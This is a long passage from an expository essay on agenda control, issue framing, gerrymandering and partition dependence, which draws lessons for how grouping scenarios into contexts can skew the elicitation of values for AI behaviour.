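Committees have a similar problem when they split a complicated decision into parts, and voting theorists have studied it for decades. A well-known case comes from a large flying club in the 1970s, whose members had to agree on how many aircraft the club should have and of what types. Two members, the lawyer Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott, had a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they recall that early discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about which to choose. The club would meet only once and decide by majority vote.

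A club can't vote on a few hundred fleets one at a time, so an agenda sorts them into groups. One vote eliminates a group and the next divides what is left, until one fleet remains. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, argued that these groupings strongly influence the choice, and do so regularly enough for a mathematical model to predict it. In their model, someone choosing between two groups of options might vote for the group that contains their favourite, the one that avoids their least favourite, or the one that is better on average. They designed an agenda to reach the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. After several series of laboratory experiments, they concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a decision, though they did not yet know how widely this held.

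A simplified example shows how the method works. Suppose a club's 100 members are choosing between six aircraft and four, and between basic and advanced models. Most of them think the club can't afford six advanced aircraft, and everyone's last choice is four basic ones.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Six basic | Four advanced | Six advanced |
| 25 | Six advanced | Six basic | Four advanced |
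| 40 | Four advanced | Six basic | Six advanced |

If they vote on the number first, and each member backs the side that contains their first choice, six beats four by 60 to 40. Basic then beats advanced by 75 to 25, and the club gets six basic aircraft. If they vote on the type first, advanced wins by 65 to 35, and four then beats six by 75 to 25. The club gets four advanced aircraft, although its members prefer six basic ones by 60 to 40.

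Whoever writes the agenda can therefore choose between two fleets by deciding which question comes first. Elicitation by context doesn't involve a series of votes like this, because designers count the judgements in each context separately and no result removes an option from the next question. But votes without an order can still produce an unpopular result. If the members answered both questions on one ballot, six aircraft would win by 60 to 40 and advanced aircraft by 65 to 35. The club would then buy six advanced aircraft, which 75 of its 100 members like less than either of the other two fleets.

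Splitting the decision into two questions is enough to produce that last result, because the members' views about the type of aircraft depend on the number. Judgements about values can also depend on each other. A participant may be happy for an AI to be blunt about career plans as long as it is gentle with users in distress, and a process that asks about each context separately cannot record this condition.

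### When the order picks the winner

The order of votes matters most when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example with three values, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 200 to 100. Suppose a chair puts two values to a vote and then sets the winner against the third. The chair can make any of the three win by holding it back until the second vote. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C go first, C wins and then loses to B.

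Voters who know the order and each other's preferences can look ahead. When A and B go first, they can see that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, and B wins because 200 of the 300 prefer it. The order still determines the winner, but the winner is different from the one they would get without looking ahead. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, study such voters under two common parliamentary procedures. They prove that a chair can change the result by reordering the options only if there is no Condorcet winner. The simplified flying club has one, six basic aircraft, so members who looked ahead would have bought those in either voting order. Barberà and Gerber also compare simple majority with higher and lower quotas. Simple majority protects the widest range of preferences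 from manipulation, but where manipulation is possible, no single quota is always best at limiting it.

A famous theorem about the order of votes concerns options that vary in two or more dimensions, such as the sums a town might spend on schools and on parks. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that each voter has an ideal combination and prefers proposals closer to it. Usually no proposal beats all the others, because this would require a very unusual arrangement of ideals. McKelvey proved that when none does, a series of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it.

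*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the theorem to many other kinds of preferences, provided they are continuous and no two voters have the same preferences over any region of the options, however small. The series can end at a proposal that every voter likes less than some alternative.

McKelvey's theorem depends on an ordered series of votes, often a long one, so it does not apply when designers count each context separately. To use it, a chair must also know everyone's preferences, and voters must back the proposal they prefer in each vote without looking ahead. A process that compared values cards in rounds and dropped the loser each time would come closer to these conditions.

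### When dividing the questions is enough

Legislatures can avoid endless cycles by deciding one issue at a time. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Kenneth Shepsle (1979) analysed how committees, their jurisdictions, and limits on amendments make this possible. If every proposal has to stay within one jurisdiction, members can reach an outcome that no permitted proposal would beat. Shepsle called this a structure-induced equilibrium because it depends on the institution as well as on what the members want.

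Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that when members vote separately on each issue, the outcome on each one is the median of their preferred positions. Defining the issues differently can change the outcome. Suppose a council has three members. One wants no new spending, one wants $6 million for schools and nothing for parks, and one wants $6 million for parks and nothing for schools. Each prefers budgets closer to their own. If they vote on schools and parks separately, the median is zero for both, so they spend nothing. If they instead vote on the total and on the gap between the two budgets, the median total is $6 million and the median gap is zero, so schools and parks get $3 million each.

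The order of the questions makes no difference in either case. Two of the three members prefer the $3 million budgets to spending nothing, because those amounts are closer to what they want. But a council that considers schools and parks separately will never vote on that pair of budgets, because no single proposal can change both.

The social scientists Feld and Grofman use the name "Schattschneider set" for all the outcomes that different definitions of the issues can produce in this way. In their example of faculty hiring, a department may settle the level of a post before its subfield. They note that committee jurisdictions in the United States Congress work roughly like this. Contexts resemble these jurisdictions. In the example with six scenarios, "home" and "work" cut across "life-changing decisions" and "everyday choices", much as the total and the gap cut across schools and parks.

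Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. Fabrizio Cariani, Marc Pauly and Josh Snyder examined it in *Decision Framing in Judgment Aggregation* (2008), a study of groups that vote on logically connected propositions. Suppose three people are deciding how an AI should respond to a user with a health worry:

| | Give an opinion? | Suggest a doctor? | Do both or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
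| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A person's answers to any two of these questions determine their answer to the third, so the designers need to ask only two. If they ask whether to give an opinion and whether to suggest a doctor, the AI does both. If they ask whether to give an opinion and whether to do both or neither, it gives an opinion but doesn't suggest a doctor. If they ask whether to suggest a doctor and whether to do both or neither, it suggests a doctor but doesn't give an opinion. Again, the order of the questions doesn't matter.

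Cariani and colleagues argue that a good voting rule should give the same answer however designers frame the questions, as long as the framings are logically equivalent. They found reasonable rules that do this, but a rule that has to settle every question can't also treat everyone's judgements alike. A group can avoid this problem by leaving some questions open.

A broad question can also produce a winner that people reject in every part of it. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, which takes its name from Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties. In the usual version, voters choose the party they agree with on most issues, and the winning party turns out to hold the minority view on every issue. It works in the same way with values and contexts:

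| | Distress | Decisions | Learning | One choice for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | A | B | A |
| Person 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Person 3 | B | A | A | A |
| Person 4 | B | B | B | B |
| Person 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Winner | B, 3–2 | B, 3–2 | B, 3–2 | A, 3–2 |

If the designers ask about each context separately, value B wins all three. If they ask one question about all three together, and each person names the value they prefer in most of the contexts, A wins. The proof that a pooled winner must win some context still holds, because it applies to the total of separate judgements, and B has nine of the 15 here. The result reverses because each person combines their three preferences into one before voting. Designers can therefore merge contexts by adding up separate answers or by asking a broader question, and the two methods can produce different winners.

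Dividing a question into contexts can be enough to produce the paradox, but not if B's support averages three quarters or more across the contexts. A wins the broad question only if more than half of the people favour A in more than half of the contexts, and A must then have more than a quarter of all the separate judgements.

### Deciding who votes on what

A chair can also control an election by dividing the voters. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick imagined a chair who knows how everyone will vote and wants a particular candidate to win. The chair may split the voters into two groups, each of which picks a candidate, and then have everyone vote between the groups' winners. Suppose 40 people support A, 35 support B, and 25 support C with B as their second choice. A would win a single plurality vote, in which the candidate with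 the most first choices wins. But if the chair puts A's supporters in one group and everyone else in the other, A and B reach the final, and B wins by 60 to 40.

The chair may instead split the candidates, so that all the voters choose among one set before a final vote. How hard it is to find a successful split depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, finding a successful split of the candidates is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. *Anyone but Him* (2007), by Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe, shows that splitting the voters is easy if tied candidates within a group are all eliminated, but hard if they all advance. Under a rule that elects only Condorcet winners, splitting the candidates is easy and splitting the voters is hard.

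NP-hardness gives value elicitation little protection, because it concerns the worst cases as the numbers grow. A laptop could check all 203 ways to group six scenarios in an instant. Designers can also change the result without seeking a particular winner, simply by trying a few prompts and keeping the contexts that seem most sensible. However, Bartholdi and colleagues' schemes need a final vote after the division. Elicitation by context usually stops before such a vote, and the winner in each context governs only that context.

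Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested a scheme of this kind in two experiments at the California Institute of Technology. In each, ten students repeatedly chose one of 15 options as a group. Payments determined the students' preferences. A student earned $2.50 if the group chose their top-ranked option and 17 cents if it chose their lowest. One option, A, would have beaten each of the others by at least six votes to four.

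The experimenters did not change the options or preferences. They put five students in each of two subcommittees, gave each subcommittee seven options, and had the whole group vote on the two winners. When they wanted option B to win, for example, they placed A in a subcommittee where three of the five members preferred option G. Once the subcommittee had chosen G, B beat it by six votes to four in the full group, although A would have beaten B by the same margin. The full groups chose the experimenters' target in 27 of 30 decisions. Option K would have lost to eight of the other options in a straight vote, but the groups chose it all six times it was the target.

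This method required knowing everyone's preferences in detail. In another version, the experimenters mainly needed to know each subcommittee chair's favorite option, because only the chair could second a motion and so bring it to a vote. The groups chose the target in 10 of 30 decisions, close to the 12 that Plott and Merlob had predicted. The chair could block proposals but needed a majority to pass one, so other options often survived.

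According to the paper's abstract, participants thought the mechanism was fair, but their questionnaire answers were more mixed. In the version without powerful chairs, 80% thought the results accurately reflected the group's preferences and 55% thought the procedure was fair. With powerful chairs, the figures were 25% and 15%. The students objected much more to a visible advantage for one person than to the behind-the-scenes assignments, which gave the experimenters more control. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 students, but they are a reason for caution about the 89% of participants in the moral graph study who thought their value's position was fair. People may think a procedure is fair even when someone has arranged the comparisons to favour a result.

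Plott and Merlob's scheme needs a final vote to produce one winner for everyone. But A usually lost at the earlier stage, because of who was in the subcommittee and which options they had. An option can lose this way in value elicitation without any sequence of votes. In the moral graph study, participants sorted themselves by choosing a scenario, and software chose which cards each of them compared. Plott and Merlob also stress that their method works only if the subcommittees don't coordinate. Their experiment did not allow discussion, and 94.5% of votes on motions went to the option the voter preferred. People who take part alone in an online elicitation have even less chance to coordinate.

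### Limits on the agenda setter

An agenda setter has less power when people agree about what separates the options. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, for example from least to most cautious, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Miller sets out Duncan Black's result that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Majorities then can't form a cycle, so a chair who puts the options to a vote in pairs gets the same winner in any order. Feld and Grofman argue that preferences need to be only partly single-peaked for cycles to become unlikely, so cycles are rarer than theorists had generally thought.

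This protects a group from manipulation through the order of votes, but not through the way scenarios are grouped into contexts. The example with six scenarios has only two values, so no cycle is possible, yet regrouping the scenarios changed how many of them A governed. Even if each context has a stable majority, redrawing the contexts changes which majorities form.

Stability can also help other people who want to influence a group. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) consider a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns from the result. If there is a Condorcet winner whatever the members learn, changing the agenda has no effect. But Anesi and Yu prove that an interest group can then get its favourite policy adopted once, by lobbying or some other means, without any risk that the committee will adopt it less often over any period than it would have otherwise. When the agenda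 does matter, this can backfire, because what the committee learns may lead it to choose other policies. The theorem requires repeated choices, so it does not apply to a single elicitation, but it could matter to a developer that repeats an elicitation as participants see how the AI behaves.

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that cycles often make majority decisions arbitrary, and he expected groups' choices to swing widely. Laboratory committees have been more stable than that. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had five-person committees choose a point on a plane, with members free to propose changes. For some committees, one point beat every other. For others, the researchers moved one member's ideal point slightly so that no unbeaten point existed. Those committees' choices were only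 slightly more scattered and still clustered near the middle.

These committees had no single agenda setter and their members could propose freely, so their stability is weak evidence against the power of someone who arranges the choices. In Plott and Merlob's experiments, one option beat all the others, which should have made the groups very stable, but the experimenters could still steer them away from it.

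Even a chair with full control of the agenda faces limits. In the two-dimensional setting of McKelvey's theorem, a median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If one proposal beats all others, the yolk shrinks to a single point. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that if the yolk has radius *r*, one vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* further from the yolk's centre, and *k* votes at most 2*kr*. Moving the outcome towards the centre never takes more than two votes.

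To reach an extreme outcome, the chair therefore needs many proposals that jump back and forth across the plane. A rule against large jumps makes this harder. Suppose *r* is 1 and each proposal must be within six units of the last. A single vote can then move the outcome outwards by less than 0.6 units from ten units out, and by only about 0.2 from 30 units out. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters' ideals, especially in large groups.

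The same geometry limits how far anyone can move the outcome by redefining the issues. If two issues are at right angles, such as schools and parks, or the total and the gap, the outcome is the point where two median lines cross. Each line passes within *r* of the yolk's centre, so the crossing is at most √2 × *r*, or about 1.4*r*, from the centre. For the three-member council, *r* is about $1.8 million, so the limit is about $2.5 million. Spending nothing is at that limit, while the $3 million budgets are $1.8 million from the centre.

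This bound is not reassuring for value elicitation, because the values in a moral graph are separate cards rather than points in a space like this, where a compromise is available between any two. There may be nothing halfway between a card about discipline and one about curiosity, so moving a few scenarios across a context's boundary can replace its governing value with a very different one.

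## Electoral districts, and how far the comparison holds

Most legislators in the United States represent a single district, so whoever draws the districts can help a party win without changing anyone's vote. American politicians have long done this, and it has been called gerrymandering since 1812, when the word was coined to describe a map of Massachusetts.

Mapmakers do this by packing and cracking. Packing concentrates a party's voters in a few districts, which it wins by far more votes than it needs. Cracking spreads the party's voters over many districts, where they fall short of a majority. Suppose a state has 300 Green voters, 200 Purple voters and five districts of 100 voters each. If every district has 60 Greens and 40 Purples, the map cracks the Purples and Green wins all five seats. A Purple mapmaker could instead pack 90 Greens into each of two districts, leaving 40 in each of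 the other three. Purple would then win three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. Schaller (2026), in *Dumb and dummymander*, puts typical majorities at 75% to 95% in packed districts and about 55% in the seats the mapmaker's party hopes to win.

Contexts can pack and crack judgements in the same way. In the earlier six-scenario example, "life-changing decisions" packs the support for value A, which wins only that context. "Home" and "work" crack the support for value B, which loses both contexts even though it has a majority in four scenarios.

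### How few votes can win

Suppose two parties compete in 2*m* + 1 districts, each with 2*w* + 1 voters. A majority of seats is *m* + 1, and each of those seats takes at least *w* + 1 votes. The smallest share of the vote that can win a majority of seats is therefore

(*m* + 1)(*w* + 1) / ((2*m* + 1)(2*w* + 1)).

Both (*m* + 1)/(2*m* + 1) and (*w* + 1)/(2*w* + 1) are slightly more than a half, so the result is always more than a quarter, but it approaches a quarter as *m* and *w* grow. With five districts of five voters, the minimum is nine votes out of 25, or 36%. With 435 districts of 1,001 voters, it is about 25.1%. To win with so few votes, a party must win just over half of the districts by one vote each and get no votes anywhere else. By the same reasoning, a party's share of the seats is always less than twice its share of the votes.

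Real elections rarely come close to this limit, but the results can still be lopsided. In November 2026, Democrats won about 53% of the vote for the US House of Representatives in Texas but only 14 of the state's 38 seats (37%), according to *How Texas Republicans' 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (Birenbaum, 2026).

### The maps of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census (Congressional Research Service, *Mid-Decade Congressional Redistricting*, 2025). In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Republican states to redraw theirs early. Texas did so in August, and California's Democrats responded with a new map. Levitt, in *All About Redistricting*, counts five states that redrew their maps without a court order: California, Florida, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas. Several others had new maps for legal reasons. Missouri's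 legislature also passed a map, but the state did not use it in 2026, and voters rejected it that November. Federal courts could not block a map for favouring a party, because the Supreme Court had ruled out such claims in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019).

The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, an article that sides with the Democrats, gives a simple measure of how much the new lines mattered by counting the 2024 presidential vote under both sets of maps. Trump carried 230 of the 435 districts under the 2024 maps and would have carried 234 under the 2026 maps. His lead in the median district by Trump margin rose from 3.1 points to 4.5, although he won the national vote by only 1.5.

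In the 2026 elections, the Democrats overcame this advantage with a national lead of 13.5 points (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026). They won at least 259 seats, with three races undecided (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Republicans won only two of the 15 districts they had redrawn to gain seats, with another going to a runoff. CNN's Aaron Blake, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), concluded that the redrawing had lost the party seats overall.

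However, the number of districts gained is a poor measure of a map's effect, because many voters had also changed their minds since 2024. A better measure compares the 2026 results with what the same votes would have produced under the 2024 maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the old maps. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only North Carolina's map had backfired, and only barely. Such estimates can't fully account for the different candidates who might have run under the old maps.

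Cracking the other side's voters can leave a party with many narrow majorities, which a small shift in opinion can overturn all at once. This happened to Republicans in North Carolina, who had held 10 of the state's 14 seats and were left with three. Rakich calculates that they would have won 10 if the Democrats' margin had been five points lower in every race. Indiana's senate rejected a map intended to help Republicans. The map might have given Democrats eight of the state's nine seats in 2026, according to an analysis cited by Hunt, in *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida*.

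### Lopsided results that nobody planned

A party with 40% of the vote in every neighbourhood will lose every district, whoever draws the map. In *Locating the Representational Baseline* (2019), Moon Duchin and colleagues found that Massachusetts came close to this. Republicans often win 30% to 40% of the statewide vote there, but at the time they had not won a House seat since 1994. They concluded that in several elections, every valid map would have given Democrats all nine seats.

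District results alone may not show whether geography is responsible for an election's outcome. *The Geography and Election Outcome (GEO) Metric* (Campisi, Somersille and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary states where a party has 45% of the vote and wins four of ten seats. Both states have the same list of district results, including four districts that the party loses with 46%. In one state, these four border districts that the party wins easily, so a small change to the lines could have made some of them competitive. In the other, they lie together in the south, separated from the party's strongholds by two districts where it has almost no support. By the paper's measure, the party could have been competitive in three more districts in the first state, while neither party has an advantage in the second.

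Boundaries can also change statistics when nobody is competing for seats. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In *A Million or So Correlation Coefficients* (1979), Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor examined whether parts of Iowa with more elderly people voted more Republican. They used a correlation, which runs from −1, when one quantity falls steadily as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. Across Iowa's 99 counties, it was 0.35. They then merged the counties into six areas in several ways. The correlation was 0.27 for the state's congressional districts, 0.48 for districts Republicans had proposed, 0.63 for districts Democrats had proposed, and 0.86 for areas grouped by how urban or rural they were. By searching for groupings that gave extreme results, they could get almost any correlation between −1 and +1.

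The same can happen when designers report a pattern across contexts. Suppose users in four scenarios score 10, 14, 18 and 22 on a scale of distress, and value A gets 50%, 40%, 60% and 50% of the judgements. If the designers merge the first two scenarios and the last two, A has 45% support in the calmer context and 55% in the more distressed one. If they merge the first with the third and the second with the fourth, A has 55% in the calmer context and 45% in the more distressed one. They could therefore use the same judgements to report either that distress makes people favour A or that it makes them favour B.

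### Where contexts differ from districts

Unlike electoral districts, which divide voters, contexts divide the scenarios that people judge. A Green voter in a packed district has no say in any other district, but a participant in an elicitation may judge scenarios in a dozen contexts and be in the majority in some of them. Packing judgements therefore need not silence any particular group, although it will if the same people are in the minority everywhere. Asking the same people about several scenarios also gives designers information that an election can't. If 92% of a group favour A when a marriage is at stake and only 40% of them do for a broadband plan, the difference can't be due to who was asked.

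The winners of districts also sit together in a legislature, where a bare majority can decide an issue for everyone. A value that applies in 51% of contexts has no effect in the other 49%, so the halfway mark that makes gerrymandering so rewarding has no special importance here. But distortions in different contexts can't cancel out, because a user in distress who gets an answer based on an unpopular value isn't helped by an opposite error in advice about money. In a legislature, distortions sometimes do cancel out. In 2024, Republicans' 220 House seats to the Democrats' 215 almost exactly matched the national vote, even though a third of states had a significant tilt, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Sentinel Colorado.

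Congressional districts within a state must have nearly equal populations. No such rule applies to contexts, and the quarter bound fails without it. Suppose two contexts have 470 judgements each and three have 20 each. A value could win the three small contexts with 11 judgements in each, and so govern three of the five contexts with only 33 of the 1,000 judgements. This matters if designers treat contexts equally, for example by training a model on the same number of conversations from each.

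The bound holds again if each context counts in proportion to its judgements. A value that wins contexts containing more than half of all judgements must then have won more than half of the judgements in those contexts, and so more than a quarter overall. But designers decide how many judgements to collect in each context, and they may collect many about situations that seldom arise. The bound also assumes only two values. With ten, the winner of a context may need only slightly more than a tenth of its judgements, which lowers the bound to about 5%. Even real districts don't fully meet the assumptions. They have equal populations but, as Campisi and colleagues note, very different turnouts, so a party that does well where turnout is low could win a majority of seats with less than a quarter of the votes.

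Districts usually also have to be in one piece. If the six scenarios lay along a road and each context had to be an unbroken stretch of it, only 32 of the 203 possible groupings would be allowed. But scenarios have no agreed map. The nearest equivalent is to require a natural description for each context, which would not settle the grouping because "home" and "work" sound just as natural as "life-changing decisions".

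Rules about shape do not constrain mapmakers much either. Campisi and colleagues point out that software can generate hundreds of thousands of maps with reasonable shapes, from which a party can pick the most favourable. In *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024) tested four numerical measures of fairness and found a map that stayed within reasonable limits on all four despite having an extremely large number of Democratic districts.

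The quarter bound also fails when contexts overlap, because some judgements then count more than once. Suppose 100 people judge each of six scenarios. All 100 favour value B in the first, but only one person favours it in each of the others. If the designers form five contexts by pairing the first scenario with each of the others, B wins every context by 101 to 99, even though only 105 of the 600 judgements (17.5%) favour it. This is like letting the residents of one town vote in all five districts.

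### Knowing the judgements in advance

Mapmakers can look up how people voted in earlier elections. Designers who write contexts before anyone has judged the scenarios have no similar record. Their choices still affect the result, but the designers can't reliably steer it towards a particular value.

A small pilot would change this, because even 15 judgements on a scenario will usually show which value has a 60% majority. Six scenarios would need only 90 judgements, and majorities as large as A's 85% and 92% would be very hard to miss. If a language model could predict people's judgements well, designers could compare all 203 groupings before recruiting anyone, and nobody outside the team would need to know.

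Predictions can be wrong in many places at once, though. According to Birenbaum, the Texas map relied on continued Republican votes from Latinos who had moved towards Trump in 2024. But Democrat Henry Cuellar won by 36 points in a district Trump would have carried by 10, and Republicans gained only one of their five targets. A language model that underestimated how much people care about privacy might make the same mistake in every context where privacy matters. Designers could protect a favoured value against such errors by aiming for larger majorities, but the value would then win fewer contexts. If every context had the same number of judgements and 40% of all judgements favoured the value, it could win just under 80% of the contexts by the narrowest margins, but at most two-thirds if it needed 60% support in each.

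Designers may not need predictions. A state has to fix its districts before people vote, but a team running an elicitation can group scenarios after it has seen the judgements. It can also change the prompt that matches new conversations to contexts once it knows which value governs each context. The prompt can change without anyone outside the company noticing, whereas district lines are public, so journalists could compare the 2024 and 2026 maps.

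### Which lessons transfer

Packing and cracking apply to contexts almost unchanged, since both depend only on how a boundary divides judgements. The quarter bound is much less useful. It could reassure the public only if a process had two values, contexts that did not overlap, and a rule that weighted each context by its number of judgements, and a moral graph meets none of these conditions.

Districting also shows why it is risky to infer intent from results. Republicans lost a seat in Texas under a map that helped them, and a value can similarly lose even when the contexts favour it. Democrats could win every seat in Massachusetts without a biased map, and one value may win every context because most people prefer it in every scenario. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to apply the same judgements to other reasonable context boundaries, much as districting researchers compare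 a map with thousands of computer-generated alternatives.

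## How the categories offered change the answers people give

In the cases so far, designers grouped and counted the same judgements in different ways. The categories people see can also change the judgements themselves. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people at Wesleyan University, mostly undergraduates, to divide the university's financial aid among six brackets of family income. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for everything above. The other group saw one bracket for incomes up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 94.7% of the money to families earning up to $75,000, and the second gave them 49.4%.

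The experiment repeated one in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), in which graduate students gave these families 95.9% and 47.7%. Both teams told participants that the brackets were arbitrary. In another of the 2005 studies, participants divided a hypothetical donation among one international charity fund and four local ones. They gave the international fund 21% when all five funds appeared in one list, and 55% when the local funds appeared under a single "local" heading.

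In *partition dependence*, people spread money, choices or probability too evenly over the categories they are shown, so their answers depend on how someone has divided the options.

### Probabilities and descriptions

Decision analysts often ask experts to estimate the probability of each event on a list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies of such judgements and found a bias towards giving every event the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little. Simpler explanations, such as events coming to mind more easily when listed, could not fully account for the results.

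The wording of a question can suggest categories even without a list. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 American participants to repeat four experiments from 2003. They asked some participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the average answer was 32% for the first and 27% for the second. When participants had read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, a similar change of wording lowered the average estimate of the applicant's chances from 60% to 48%. Ding and Feldman found no clear effect on a question about share prices or on a choice between bets, and most of the effects they found were weaker than in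 the originals.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains why descriptions matter. In the theory, people judge a description of an event, and its probability depends on how much evidence the description brings to mind. If *s*(*A*) is the support for description *A*, the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Splitting a category into its parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, so they may find more support for the parts combined than they found for the whole. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of American deaths were from natural causes. Their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

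Random error could produce the same pattern. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and that they misclassify each case with a small probability *d*. An event with true probability *P* gets an average estimate of *d* + (1 − 2*d*)*P*. Each part's estimate includes its own *d*, so the estimates for *n* parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the estimate for the whole. With *d* at 7.5%, the estimates for the three natural causes would add up to 15 points more than the estimate for the whole, which is the gap that Tversky and Koehler found. The model also explains why people's estimates for an event and its opposite add up to about 100% on average. Designers would face the same problem under either explanation, because a longer list of parts gets a larger total.

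### Splitting a value into several headings

Analysts also ask people how much different objectives matter to them. Unlike probability estimates, which have correct answers, these weights can be checked only against the person's own view. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found a *splitting bias*, in which people give an objective more weight when it is presented as several sub-objectives.

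*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) models this much as Fox and Clemen explain probabilities, with people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a judged probability as a mix of a person's own belief and an equal share. A simple version for values is

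*R* = λ*W* + (1 − λ) × *k*/*n*,

where *W* is the person's own weight for a value, *R* is the weight they report, and the value has *k* of the *n* headings on the list. The number λ runs from 0, when people just divide the total equally, to 1, when the headings have no effect.

Suppose someone's own weights for an AI's behaviour are 50% for honesty, 40% for privacy and 10% for kindness, and λ is 0.7. The designers first give each value one heading. They then replace "privacy" with "medical privacy", "financial privacy" and "family privacy", which makes five headings.

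| | Own weight | Reported, one heading each | Reported, privacy under three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 50% | 45% | 41% |
| Privacy | 40% | 38% | 46% |
| Kindness | 10% | 17% | 13% |

Privacy now ranks first, although the person's own weights have not changed. Its equal share rose from a third to three fifths, which added eight points to its reported weight.

Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, asked 165 Americans how wealth should ideally be divided among five groups of the population. When the groups were equal fifths, participants gave the richest fifth 27% of the wealth on average. When the richest fifth made up three of the five groups, they gave it 48%. If the model holds, λ is about 0.48 and participants' own ideal for the richest fifth is about 35%, so equal shares had just over half the weight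 in their answers. In the charity study, the international fund's 21% and 55% are close to the 20% and 50% that equal shares alone would produce.

The model fails on the financial aid experiment, where it can fit the results only if participants wanted 119% of the money to go to families earning up to $75,000. In both versions, participants gave the most to the poorest bracket and progressively less to each richer one. They seem to have applied a sliding scale to whichever list they saw, so the list affected whom they considered poor as well as how evenly they divided the money. Designers who corrected only for a tendency toward equal shares would get this case badly wrong.

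### Choosing a single option

Participants in value elicitation sometimes divide up a total, as in a four-way budget task from DeepMind, but more often they pick a single answer. Grouping can still affect that answer, although a bias towards equal shares can't do so directly. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein had 299 people choose one of six items from each of four menus. The participants knew that some of them would receive an item they had chosen. Each menu listed three items of one type separately and combined three of another type into one entry. When the animal charities had separate entries, 85% of participants chose one of them, compared with 53% when they shared an entry. Across the four menus, listing a type's items separately raised the share of people choosing that type by 36 percentage points.

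Later studies by Tannenbaum and colleagues supported the explanation that people take separate entries as a sign of what others usually choose. The researchers also considered whether separate entries simply attract more attention. That should make people avoid unpleasant options when they are listed separately, but the researchers did not find this. If an elicitation lists three contexts about family life and one called "other", participants may also take the list as a sign that the designers or the public consider family life more important.

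### What reduces the effect

Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* suggests this may be because people who can draw on fewer relevant examples rely more on their starting assumption of equal chances. Fox, Ratner and Lieb also found weaker effects among people with relevant experience or stronger preferences.

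Having a personal stake may not protect people from the influence of the categories. Wesleyan had recently had a heated debate about aid, and 71 of the participants in Xing and colleagues' first experiment were receiving it, but they were no less affected by the brackets than the others. The researchers then showed another 98 people both sets of brackets side by side and had the last digit of each person's student number determine which set they filled in. Participants allocated 93.0% or 51.7% to families earning up to $75,000, depending on the set. The gap was 41 points, compared with 45 before, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Telling people that the categories were arbitrary, or even showing them the alternative, therefore did little to reduce the effect in this task.

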